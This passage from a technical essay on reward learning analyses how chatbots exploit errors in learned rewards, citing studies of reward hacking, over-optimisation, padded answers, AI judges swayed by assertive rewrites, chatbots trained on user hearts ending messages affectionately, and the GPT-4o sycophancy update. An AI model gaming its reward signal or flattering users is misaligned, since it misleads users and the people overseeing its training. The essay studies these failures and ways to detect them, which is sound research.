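Gao and colleagues used a similar design and found that as they selected harder, the true score rose at first and then fell. The simple model can't explain the fall, because with independent normal errors the true score should keep rising, only more slowly than the learned reward. They conclude that the errors must have had a different distribution or that selection did some other kind of damage. Their labels had no human biases either, since the large model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one. The fall therefore came from what the smaller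 models failed to learn, and any method variance from human feedback would add to it.

### Averaging methods that share errors

Averaging two methods with independent method parts halves the method variance, from 0.5 to 0.25. The value of the chosen answer rises from 1.91 to 2.10, and the overstatement falls from 0.96 to 0.52. The improvement is smaller if the methods share some of their errors:

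| Learned reward | Method variance | Gain in learned reward | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 0.50 | 2.87 | 1.91 |
| Average of two, independent method parts | 0.25 | 2.62 | 2.10 |
| Average of two, method parts correlated at 0.5 | 0.375 | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Average of two, identical method parts | 0.50 | 2.87 | 1.91 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the general formula. For J methods whose method parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ,

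method variance of the average = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If the methods' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of methods leaves half of the original variance, as much as averaging two independent methods would. If the methods are unbiased and their errors are independent, the error of the average approaches zero as methods are added. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the shortfall in true reward then shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of reward models.

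Real reward models are far from independent. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that averaging several of them reduced the exploitation of errors, especially when the models had been trained differently from the first stage onwards. But some exploits survived because every model in the group made the same mistake. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four AI judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another AI judge, and a random error by that judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the others.

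Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If the true quality of some answers were higher and the shared error on them lower by the same amount, every score would be the same.

The models in these groups all did the same kind of judging. A reward model trained on ratings and one trained on comparisons may share fewer errors, which is a reason to combine feedback types even if each is flawed. But length and reading order influence both ratings and comparisons, so the errors that come from each method are unlikely to be independent.

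### Rare but enormous errors

The calculation also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that one answer in a thousand contains a string of text that confuses the reward model and adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 to the answer's score. Among 64 answers, there is a 6% chance of at least one such glitch, so the average gain in value falls only from 1.91 to about 1.8. Among 5,000 answers, at least one glitch is almost certain, and the answer with the largest glitch is chosen regardless of its value. The average gain is then close to zero, compared with about 3 without glitches, so choosing from 5,000 answers gives worse results than choosing from 64.

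*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. When errors are independent of value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the answers that score above a threshold become no better than average as the threshold rises. When the errors are independent and light-tailed, the value of those answers keeps rising without limit.

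Developers usually penalise a chatbot in training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help, because a chatbot can behave as before nearly all the time and occasionally give an answer whose learned reward is far too high. Best-of-n sampling is safer in that it limits how large this overstatement can get, at least for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for these rewards, the selected answer's learned reward grows only slowly with the number of answers sampled. The gain could still be mostly error.

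The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to be light-tailed. The researchers used them to score 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 chatbot outputs, and most of the resulting distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for text with extreme scores and found nothing dramatic. But they tested only a few small models and could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they may have missed much larger errors.

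Errors that depend on an answer's value can also cause problems. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, a method scores unusually good and unusually bad answers exactly but is erratic for ordinary ones. Its scores are right on average at every level of value, but strong selection still picks ordinary answers, however many answers the chatbot writes, because only ordinary ones can get extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and value explains why the true score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

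### Errors a chatbot can and cannot exploit

Random error is much less harmful than an error of the same size that is specific to one method. Suppose a person scores the 64 answers and the variance of 0.5 comes from careless slips. The chosen answer's value still rises by only 1.91, so the slips do some harm. But if the same person scores that answer again, the slips don't repeat, and the second score shows the correct gain. A chatbot also can't learn to produce answers that benefit from slips, because slips follow no pattern.

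If an error specific to one method is the same for every answer to a prompt, it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. If an annotator adds two points to every answer about gardening because they like the subject, the best gardening answer still gets the highest score. Afrin and Shihab separate these offsets from errors that vary between answers, and show that the offsets cancel out of the loss from choosing the wrong answer. The offsets can still mislead a developer who checks a judge by correlating its scores with human scores across many prompts. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Landesberg in which such a correlation made a judge look far better at picking the best of four answers than it was, because much of the agreement was about which prompts got good answers.

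The dangerous method parts are those tied to features that the chatbot can produce. Suppose the method part in the best-of-64 example is entirely a preference for longer answers, which the annotators would reject on reflection. The chosen answer is then on average 1.35 standard deviations longer than usual, which is longer than about 91% of the chatbot's answers. If the developer trains the chatbot on the chosen answers, its typical answer gets longer, and the next round of selection starts from these longer answers.

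Training can also make answers far longer than any of the original 64. In this example, each extra standard deviation of length adds 0.71 to the method part. If that much padding also lowers an answer's value by 0.3, the learned reward still rises by 0.41. Lengthening answers by five standard deviations will then raise their learned reward by 2.0 and lower their value by 1.5. Early in training, gains in learned reward may come mostly from real improvements, and later mostly from padding. The true score would then rise and later fall, even though the bias is modest and has no heavy tail.

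Since some people in PRISM asked for longer answers, a developer who removes every effect of length will also remove a real preference.

### Distracting an AI judge

Researchers can test whether one feedback type is easier to exploit than another by adding an irrelevant feature to an answer and seeing whether the judgement changes. Two groups did this with AI models as judges, which developers often use in place of human annotators. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four open models judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from several chatbots. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes.

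When the judges compared the two answers directly, the rewritten one became the winner in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7, this happened in about 9% of cases. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three features. Judges with around 70 billion parameters were affected about as much as those with 3 billion.

Nobody can say for certain which MT-Bench answer is better, so some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to a better-written answer. The study also had no neutral rewrite to show how often any change in wording would alter the result. A second experiment avoids the first problem by asking judges only whether an answer followed three formatting rules, which a computer could check. When two answers followed the rules equally well, judges who scored them separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges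 who compared them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, and tended to favour the answer with the irrelevant feature. When an answer that broke one or two of the rules sounded assertive, judges comparing the two often chose it over the correct answer, while separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit this. They took the three lowest-ranked chatbots on a leaderboard and made their answers more assertive. All three rose considerably when the ranking used comparisons, but the ranking changed less when it used scores.

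Scores could resist distraction only because they are insensitive to all differences between answers. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) helps check this because it tested judges on both misleading and ordinary pairs. In the 319 misleading pairs, the worse answer looked polished but failed to follow the instruction. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

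| Judge | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Comparisons were worse on misleading pairs and better on ordinary ones. A fifth judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, did better with separate scores on both kinds of pairs. The advantage of comparisons on ordinary pairs may be partly a method effect, because the human labelers also made comparisons and the same features of style may have swayed them.

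Jeong and colleagues read 100 of the judges' explanations for incorrect verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. They then had the judges assess each answer separately before comparing the two. On misleading pairs, this raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5's comparisons from 36% to 54% and Llama's from 49% to 71%. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o.

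All of these judges were AI models from 2024 or earlier, so the 35% and the 9% are not estimates for people or for current models. The closest evidence from people covers only one of the two methods. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), chatbots answered either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked their errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves and found that the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across answers, though better answers may also sound more confident.

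An assertive tone can therefore sway people even when they give scores. But the crowdworkers scored two answers at a time, so the study doesn't show how people score an answer they see alone. A human version of the distractor test would give some people the original pairs and others the rewritten ones. Half of each group would compare answers, and the other half would score single answers. The test should also include a neutral rewrite.

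### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also collect feedback from the people who use their chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of training and testing with the same signal. Users of Meta's chatbot could add a heart to a message, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to attract hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts.

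The researchers then trained new versions with this reward model alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. They also saw that heavy optimisation for hearts could make a chatbot end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

The best-of-64 calculation suggests that the 28% rise in hearts includes error specific to that method of feedback. Users often gave hearts when saying goodbye, so a chatbot could collect more of them with affectionate endings. The earlier correlation of 0.95 did not reveal this problem because it was measured before anyone had trained a chatbot to exploit the signal. Some of the increase may still reflect real satisfaction. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely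 to keep using the chatbot, although people who already liked it would probably do both.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. It began to reverse the update on 28 April because the model had become too eager to please. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks happened.

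The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some of the tests before release had the same weakness as the new signal. The update did well in a trial with a small number of users, and OpenAI says the measures it uses in such trials include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Automated tests also generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. The only warning came from a different method, in which expert testers talked with the model at length. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the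 update anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision.

The episode does not prove that thumbs ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the changes may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. OpenAI also suspects that the chatbot's memory of past conversations made flattery worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. Its account does not give the weights of the reward signals or describe a training run that left out only the thumbs ratings.

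Two explanations fit the account equally well. Thumbs ratings may have rewarded flattery directly, or the new signals may have had no such bias and only reduced the weight on the main signal, which penalised flattery. Both effects could also combine. Suppose the main signal subtracts one point for flattery and thumbs ratings add one. With weights of 70% and 30%, flattery lowers the model's score by 0.4 points. With weights of 40% and 60%, it raises the score by 0.2. A gradual shift in the weights can therefore change the model's behaviour suddenly, and several small changes can together cause a shift that none would cause alone. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without thumbs ratings, while holding the main signal's effective strength constant.

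A user who gives flattery a thumbs-up may be accurately reporting that it felt good. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier account, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". On that view, the ratings measured something users wanted at the time, and the error was to treat it as what they would want in the long run.

### Writing for votes

Votes on public websites are another kind of feedback, and they seem to reward different qualities from the ones that AI models associate with popularity. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. It ranked the answers to each question by votes, divided them into four levels, and asked language models to write answers aimed at each level. It called the changes the models made between levels "AI preference". The term is a little misleading,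 because it refers to what models write when asked to attract engagement, which may differ from what they would choose as judges.

Another language model scored both the AI-written and the real answers on logic, emotional appeal and expression. When given higher engagement targets, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. In the real answers, votes rose with emotional appeal and vivid expression, and fell slightly with explicit logic. A formula trained on AI-written answers predicted their target levels almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95) but did not predict the vote levels of real answers (−0.07). A formula trained on real answers transferred much better, predicting the target levels of AI-written answers with a correlation of 0.76.

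Four AI models asked to judge the real answers also did poorly. Their average rank correlations with votes within each question ranged from −0.13 to 0.18, compared with 0.36 for a simple formula based on the three kinds of quality. A developer who replaced users' votes with AI judgements would therefore be training on a substantially different signal.

Votes may not be closer to what people value, because they also depend on who sees an answer and when. Ranking answers within a question controls for differences in traffic between questions, but an early answer still has longer to collect votes than a late one. The study also didn't change the logic or emotional appeal of real posts, so it cannot show that these qualities caused the votes.

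One hundred annotators compared AI-written answers with matched answers from the websites and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the AI-written answer in 60% of 134 comparisons, although they thought the website answer seemed more human in 93%. After Zhang and colleagues revised the AI-written answers to explain less, annotators preferred them in 67% of comparisons, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

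These results suggest that votes and side-by-side choices may reward different things, but they don't test this directly, because the AI-written answers never appeared on the websites and so had no votes. In a better test, annotators would compare pairs of answers from the websites that were posted to the same question at about the same time but received very different numbers of votes.

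## Testing feedback with several traits and several methods at once

Meta's researchers did not discover that chatbots could collect hearts with affectionate goodbyes until they had trained some to do it. If annotators judge several traits, each by several methods, a table of the correlations can reveal some errors of this kind before training. Campbell and Fiske described such a table and how to read it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They complained that psychologists usually published only part of it, either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one. Researchers studying AI feedback have mostly done the same. Bansal and colleagues, for example, checked ratings against comparisons, but only for overall quality.

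### Nine measures of the same answers

In this invented example, an annotator compares, rates and edits 300 chatbot answers, using each method to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty separately. An answer's comparison score is the share of comparisons it wins on a trait, and its rating is a number from 1 to 5. When editing, the annotator improves one trait at a time, and answers that need less improvement score higher. A researcher subtracts each prompt's average score, so that easy prompts don't inflate the correlations, and then correlates the nine sets of scores.

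| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparisons, helpfulness | (0.70) | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Comparisons, harmlessness | 0.22 | (0.70) | | | | | | | |
| 3. Comparisons, honesty | 0.34 | 0.28 | (0.70) | | | | | | |
| 4. Ratings, helpfulness | **0.60** | 0.12 | 0.24 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| 5. Ratings, harmlessness | 0.12 | **0.60** | 0.18 | 0.32 | (0.80) | | | | |
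| 6. Ratings, honesty | 0.24 | 0.18 | **0.60** | 0.44 | 0.38 | (0.80) | | | |
| 7. Edits, helpfulness | **0.60** | 0.12 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.12 | 0.24 | (0.65) | | |
| 8. Edits, harmlessness | 0.12 | **0.60** | 0.18 | 0.12 | **0.60** | 0.18 | 0.17 | (0.65) | |
| 9. Edits, honesty | 0.24 | 0.18 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.18 | **0.60** | 0.29 | 0.23 | (0.65) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which the researcher gets by repeating each measurement. The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske proposed four criteria:

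1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation well above zero. Here they all correlate at 0.60, which is evidence of convergent validity.
2. Those correlations should be higher than correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Ratings of honesty correlate at 0.60 with comparisons on honesty and at only 0.24 with comparisons on helpfulness.
3. They should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Ratings of honesty correlate at 0.44 with ratings of helpfulness, which is again below 0.60.
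4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Helpfulness is always closest to honesty and furthest from harmlessness.

The second, third and fourth criteria test discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought the second might seem too obvious to state, but found that published measures often failed it. They expected most measures of differences between people to fail the third.

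The table also shows how much each method adds to the correlations between traits. Ratings of different traits have an average correlation of 0.38, but the average is only 0.18 when the traits are also measured by different methods. The extra 0.20 is a sign that something about rating pushes all three scores up or down together. The same subtraction gives 0.10 for comparisons and 0.05 for edits.

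Real data can look much worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the reliabilities of the two ratings (0.82 and 0.80). The honesty ratings correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The test's reliability was only 0.38, but correcting for random error in both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.22.

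### Good agreement between methods that measure the wrong thing

Suppose a second annotator forms one general impression of each answer, perhaps from how polished it sounds, and lets that impression influence every judgement. The table compares this invented annotator with the first.

| Correlation between | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.60 | 0.60 |
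| Different traits, different methods | 0.12 to 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Different traits, both by comparisons | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Different traits, both by ratings | 0.32 to 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Different traits, both by edits | 0.17 to 0.29 | 0.62 |

Both annotators have the same reliabilities and the same correlation between methods for helpfulness (0.60). But the second annotator's comparisons on honesty predict their ratings of helpfulness (0.57) almost as well as their ratings of honesty (0.60), and with a few hundred answers, a gap that small could easily be chance. Any two traits that this annotator judges by the same method also correlate more strongly than one trait judged by two methods. A researcher who looked only at helpfulness would miss this and might conclude that the two annotators' feedback was equally valid. If a developer trained an "honesty" model on the second annotator's feedback,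 it would mostly learn what impresses the annotator, and checking it with another feedback type would seem to confirm that it had learned honesty.

This is why a researcher cannot run the test with a single overall reward from each method. As in the earlier "shared bias" case, a correlation of 0.60 between two methods might include, for example, 0.35 from the trait and 0.25 from a bias that both methods share. A third method adds two more correlations, but each may contain another unknown shared bias.

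A second trait helps because the same biases should affect it too. If harmlessness and helpfulness were unrelated across the 300 answers, a correlation of 0.25 between comparisons on one trait and ratings of the other would have to come from shared bias. Helpfulness itself would then explain the remaining 0.35 of the correlation between helpfulness comparisons and helpfulness ratings.

Traits are seldom unrelated, so Campbell and Fiske usually hoped only for relative validity, meaning that measures of the same trait agree more than measures of different traits. They also warned that a near-zero correlation between measures of different traits can hide a shared bias if the traits themselves are negatively correlated. This could easily happen with chatbots, because refusing a dangerous request is harmless but unhelpful. The answers being rated should therefore include some that are helpful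 but dishonest, some that are harmless but useless, and other combinations that help distinguish the traits.

### Scoring demonstrations and corrections by trait

Annotators can easily compare or rate responses on each trait by answering a separate question about each one. Edits are harder to separate by trait because an edit usually changes several things at once. A researcher could ask for a separate edit for each trait, as in the invented example, or let people edit freely and have others label each change by its purpose. Deleting a false claim would count towards honesty, and adding a missing step would count towards helpfulness. Counting changed words would be a poor substitute for these labels, because a one-word correction can matter more than a new paragraph.

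Demonstrations are harder to include because they are new answers, so they don't directly give scores to the 300 existing ones. One solution is to ask people for demonstrations that show a particular trait, train a small reward model on the demonstrations for each trait, and use these models to score the shared set of answers. The scores would also contain any errors from training the models. To compare the methods fairly, the researcher could train models on the comparisons, ratings and edits in the same way.

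The researcher could also correlate scores across people instead of across answers. Each participant writes answers to the same prompts, and independent judges score them for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The researcher then checks whether people who write unusually honest answers also give honesty more weight in their comparisons. Differences in skill would still affect the results, because someone can value honesty but not know the facts.

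Whoever scores the demonstrations and edits becomes part of the method. If one AI judge scores both, the scores may agree because of that judge's biases. Using a separate panel of people for each feedback type and each trait would reduce this risk.

### Whether annotators tell traits apart

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which about 1,000 American annotators rated chatbot answers on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. It contains 21,362 answers with at least three annotators each. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer, used the same attributes but had one annotator per answer. The table shows how closely each attribute followed helpfulness, and how well the HelpSteer2 annotators agreed after the researchers removed inconsistent data.

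| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Annotators' agreement on helpfulness was 0.79. Averaging three annotators' scores would raise the reliability to about 0.92, still below the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness. Two different traits therefore seem to correlate more strongly than two measurements of the same trait. This is possible because the same person scored both traits in one sitting, so a lapse or a passing mood could affect both scores.

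Wang and colleagues explain the high correlation differently. Nearly all the answers were coherent (averaging 3.64 out of 4), so differences in helpfulness depended more on correctness. This is plausible, since a wrong answer to a factual question rarely helps much. The small variation in coherence may also explain why it predicted helpfulness less well than in the earlier dataset.

The low correlation for verbosity shows that annotators didn't give every attribute the same score. But verbosity is a weak test of discriminant validity, because a long answer can be good or bad, and an annotator who likes an answer has no obvious reason to call it verbose. A better test would use two desirable attributes that often occur without each other, such as honesty and politeness.

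Annotators judged these separate attributes only through ratings, and the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference covered only overall preference. The two datasets therefore can't show whether correctness and helpfulness are really so closely related or whether people just rate them alike.

Experiments can answer this more directly by changing one trait and leaving another alone. Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced a chatbot's answer with one the same chatbot had written for a different prompt. The replacement should score badly for relevance, but it should be no more likely to contain false statements or contradict itself. Annotators marked more factual errors and contradictions in the replacements, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people quickly decide an answer is bad and then find more faults in it.

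In their experiment on tone, crowdworkers and the researchers found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

| Style of answer | Errors found by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the true error rates may rank differently. The evidence is much stronger that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. A reward model trained on these judgements of factual accuracy would partly learn to reward confidence.

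Asking about traits can also change the overall judgement. When people had just checked answers for specific errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. A study that uses both overall and trait scores should therefore collect them in separate sessions or from different people.

### Good answers may be good in several ways

A developer could object that high correlations between traits are no cause for concern. A better chatbot is likely to be more correct, coherent and helpful, so these traits should correlate even if annotators judge each one perfectly. The HelpSteer2 answers came from people and from models of very different sizes, so they probably do differ in general quality.

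Campbell and Fiske found the same problem in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both words and pictures. Philip Vernon had estimated that 61% of the dependable variation came from one general factor. That factor might have reflected competence gained in workshops, or motivation and skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske concluded that it "remains uninterpretable" without more distinct traits and methods.

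Very different explanations can produce exactly the same correlations for the second invented annotator. The traits might account for 60% of the variance in each measure, with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty correlated at 0.95 with one another across these answers. Or the three traits might be unrelated and account for only 3%, while a bias shared by all the methods accounts for 57%.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the 0.94 in HelpSteer2 as proof of bias. But real quality can't explain why annotators reported more factual errors in answers that had been moved to a different prompt, because the move didn't make the answers' statements any less true. To find out how much of a general factor is bias, researchers need more answers like these, where they know that one trait has changed and another hasn't.

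### Benchmarks and simulated people

AI researchers have recently used the matrix to examine tests of AI models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias, and asked which benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order.

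One study separated the effects of concept and scoring format for three concepts (reasoning, comprehension and refusal). Benchmarks with the same format had more similar rankings, and the effect of format was twice as large as the effect of concept (0.275 against 0.138). When the study divided formats only into those scored by an AI judge and all others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. Using AI judges to score several kinds of feedback could therefore make them seem to agree more than they do. These estimates are rough because benchmark developers have not tested every concept in every format.

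The BBQ benchmark is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that they did not control for general ability, which may raise correlations between benchmarks whatever they measure.

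A study of simulated people has a design closer to what feedback research needs. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had language models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters. Each simulated person filled in a personality questionnaire, chose between actions in everyday situations, and wrote open-ended answers that an AI judge scored. All three methods measured the same six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness.

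The researchers ran 360 tests, one for each trait and pair of methods under 20 combinations of language model and character description.

| Requirement for measures of the same trait by different methods | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| They correlate significantly above zero | 99% |
| They correlate more than different traits measured by different methods | 79% |
| They correlate more than different traits measured by the same method | 71% |
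| All three | 68% |

Almost every measure showed convergence, but about a third failed at least one test of discrimination. The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination met the third requirement in only 18% of its tests. For personas built from ordinary users' chats, 75% of tests met all three requirements in one dataset and 63% did in another.

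These percentages probably overstate how well the methods would agree if they were independent. The same language model supplied all three measures of each character, and Zhang and colleagues say they cannot rule out that its general style produces some of the agreement. Measures of the same trait correlated at 0.73 on average across methods, but they correlated less with personality scores from voters on a public website, at 0.62 for the questionnaire, 0.57 for the choices and 0.52 for the free answers. The 360 tests reuse the same 75 characters, so they provide much less evidence than 360 separate experiments would.

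In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) use the matrix more loosely, to organise nine metrics for language models under headings such as instability and alignment. Their table pairs each metric with a single method, such as paraphrasing or translating the prompt, and no method appears under two traits. The classification is useful, but Campbell and Fiske's criteria cannot be applied to it because they require at least two traits measured by the same method.

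None of these three papers applies the matrix to feedback types for reward learning. Among studies of chatbot feedback, Chen and colleagues' study of stated priorities comes close to meeting the second criterion, because it found that priorities predicted ratings only when both concerned the same quality. But it checked ratings against a survey about values, not against comparisons, demonstrations or corrections.

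### Splitting scores into traits and methods

Reading a matrix by eye doesn't give an exact estimate of how much variance comes from the method, so statisticians fit factor models. Like Maul's model, these split each score into trait, method and random error. In the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea, traits can correlate with one another, and so can methods.

For the invented matrix, this model has 33 unknowns: 9 trait loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 3 between methods. The nine measures supply 45 variances and covariances, which seems like plenty. Yet at least three very different solutions reproduce the first annotator's matrix exactly:

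| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the trait, every measure | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Variance from the method, ratings | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Bias shared by any two methods | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| Correlation of helpfulness and honesty | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.20 |
| Correlation of harmlessness and honesty | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.40 |

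In solution B, for instance, comparisons and ratings of helpfulness correlate at 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60, as in solution A. Moving variance from the traits to biases shared by the methods leaves the observed correlations unchanged, as long as the correlations between traits fall to compensate. A researcher might reject solution C because helpfulness and honesty are unlikely to conflict, but would be relying on knowledge of the answers rather than on the matrix.

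The problem is this severe because the example gives every trait the same weight within a method. Real weights differ, so one solution usually fits best, but others may fit nearly as well. The software may then fail to find a solution, or return an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that this happens often, even with data simulated to suit the model.

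A common alternative leaves out the method factors and allows the errors of measures that use the same method to correlate. It is easier to fit, but it assumes that different methods have no biases in common. If solution B were true, this model would estimate the trait variance as 0.60 instead of 0.50, because it would count the shared bias as part of the trait. This is a serious weakness for feedback, since longer answers may win more comparisons and also get higher ratings. Another version keeps the method factors but forces them to be uncorrelated, which makes the same assumption.

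Michael Eid proposed a different solution in 2000, in which one method serves as the reference and only the others get method factors. If comparisons are the reference, the "trait" of helpfulness is whatever comparisons on helpfulness consistently measure. The method factor for ratings describes how ratings differ from what comparisons predict. Eid's approach makes the model easier to fit and gives each factor a clear meaning.

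The model doesn't test whether the reference method is right. If comparisons are the reference and people favor lively answers in them, liveliness becomes part of the trait, and ratings that don't reflect it will appear to have a method effect. The choice of reference also affects how valid the other methods seem. In the invented matrix, edits share about 79% of their dependable variance with comparisons but only 69% with ratings, so edits seem more valid when comparisons are the reference. Eid's model is therefore most useful when researchers have a reason to trust one method more than the rest. For chatbot feedback, that method might be a comparison that people make slowly, after checking the facts and discussing their reasons.

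Marsh and colleagues note that experts still disagree about which model is best. They suggest returning to Campbell and Fiske's criteria, but with several questions for each combination of trait and method. The researcher first uses these questions in a model that removes random error, then tests whether the differences between groups of correlations are larger than chance would explain.

Marsh and colleagues tested several traits and methods at once on 18,047 school pupils, treating five school subjects as the "methods" and measures such as interest and self-confidence as the traits. The same trait in two subjects had an average correlation of 0.43, which was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. They don't regard the influence of the subject as an error, since a pupil may really enjoy biology and feel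 good at it. A preference for lively answers could likewise be a bias in one study of feedback and a value in another, so researchers need to decide which it is before they try to remove it.

### Asking each person for fewer judgements

A full matrix takes a lot of work from annotators. With three traits and three methods, they make nine judgements of every answer, or 2,700 for a set of 300 answers, not counting any repeats to measure reliability.

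Survey researchers have developed a way to reduce this burden, called a split-ballot design, which Willem Saris, Albert Satorra and Germà Coenders described in 2004. They assign people to groups at random, and each group uses only some of the methods. For feedback, three groups would be enough:

| Group | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comparisons | Ratings |
| 2 | Ratings | Edits |
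| 3 | Edits | Comparisons |

Each person now makes six judgements per answer instead of nine, or 1,800 in total. Every pair of methods still appears in one of the groups, so the researcher can fit a single model to all three. This assumes that the groups would have responded alike if they had used the same methods, which is reasonable because people are assigned to groups at random. Half of each group should use the two methods in the opposite order, in case using the first method affects the judgements people make with the second.

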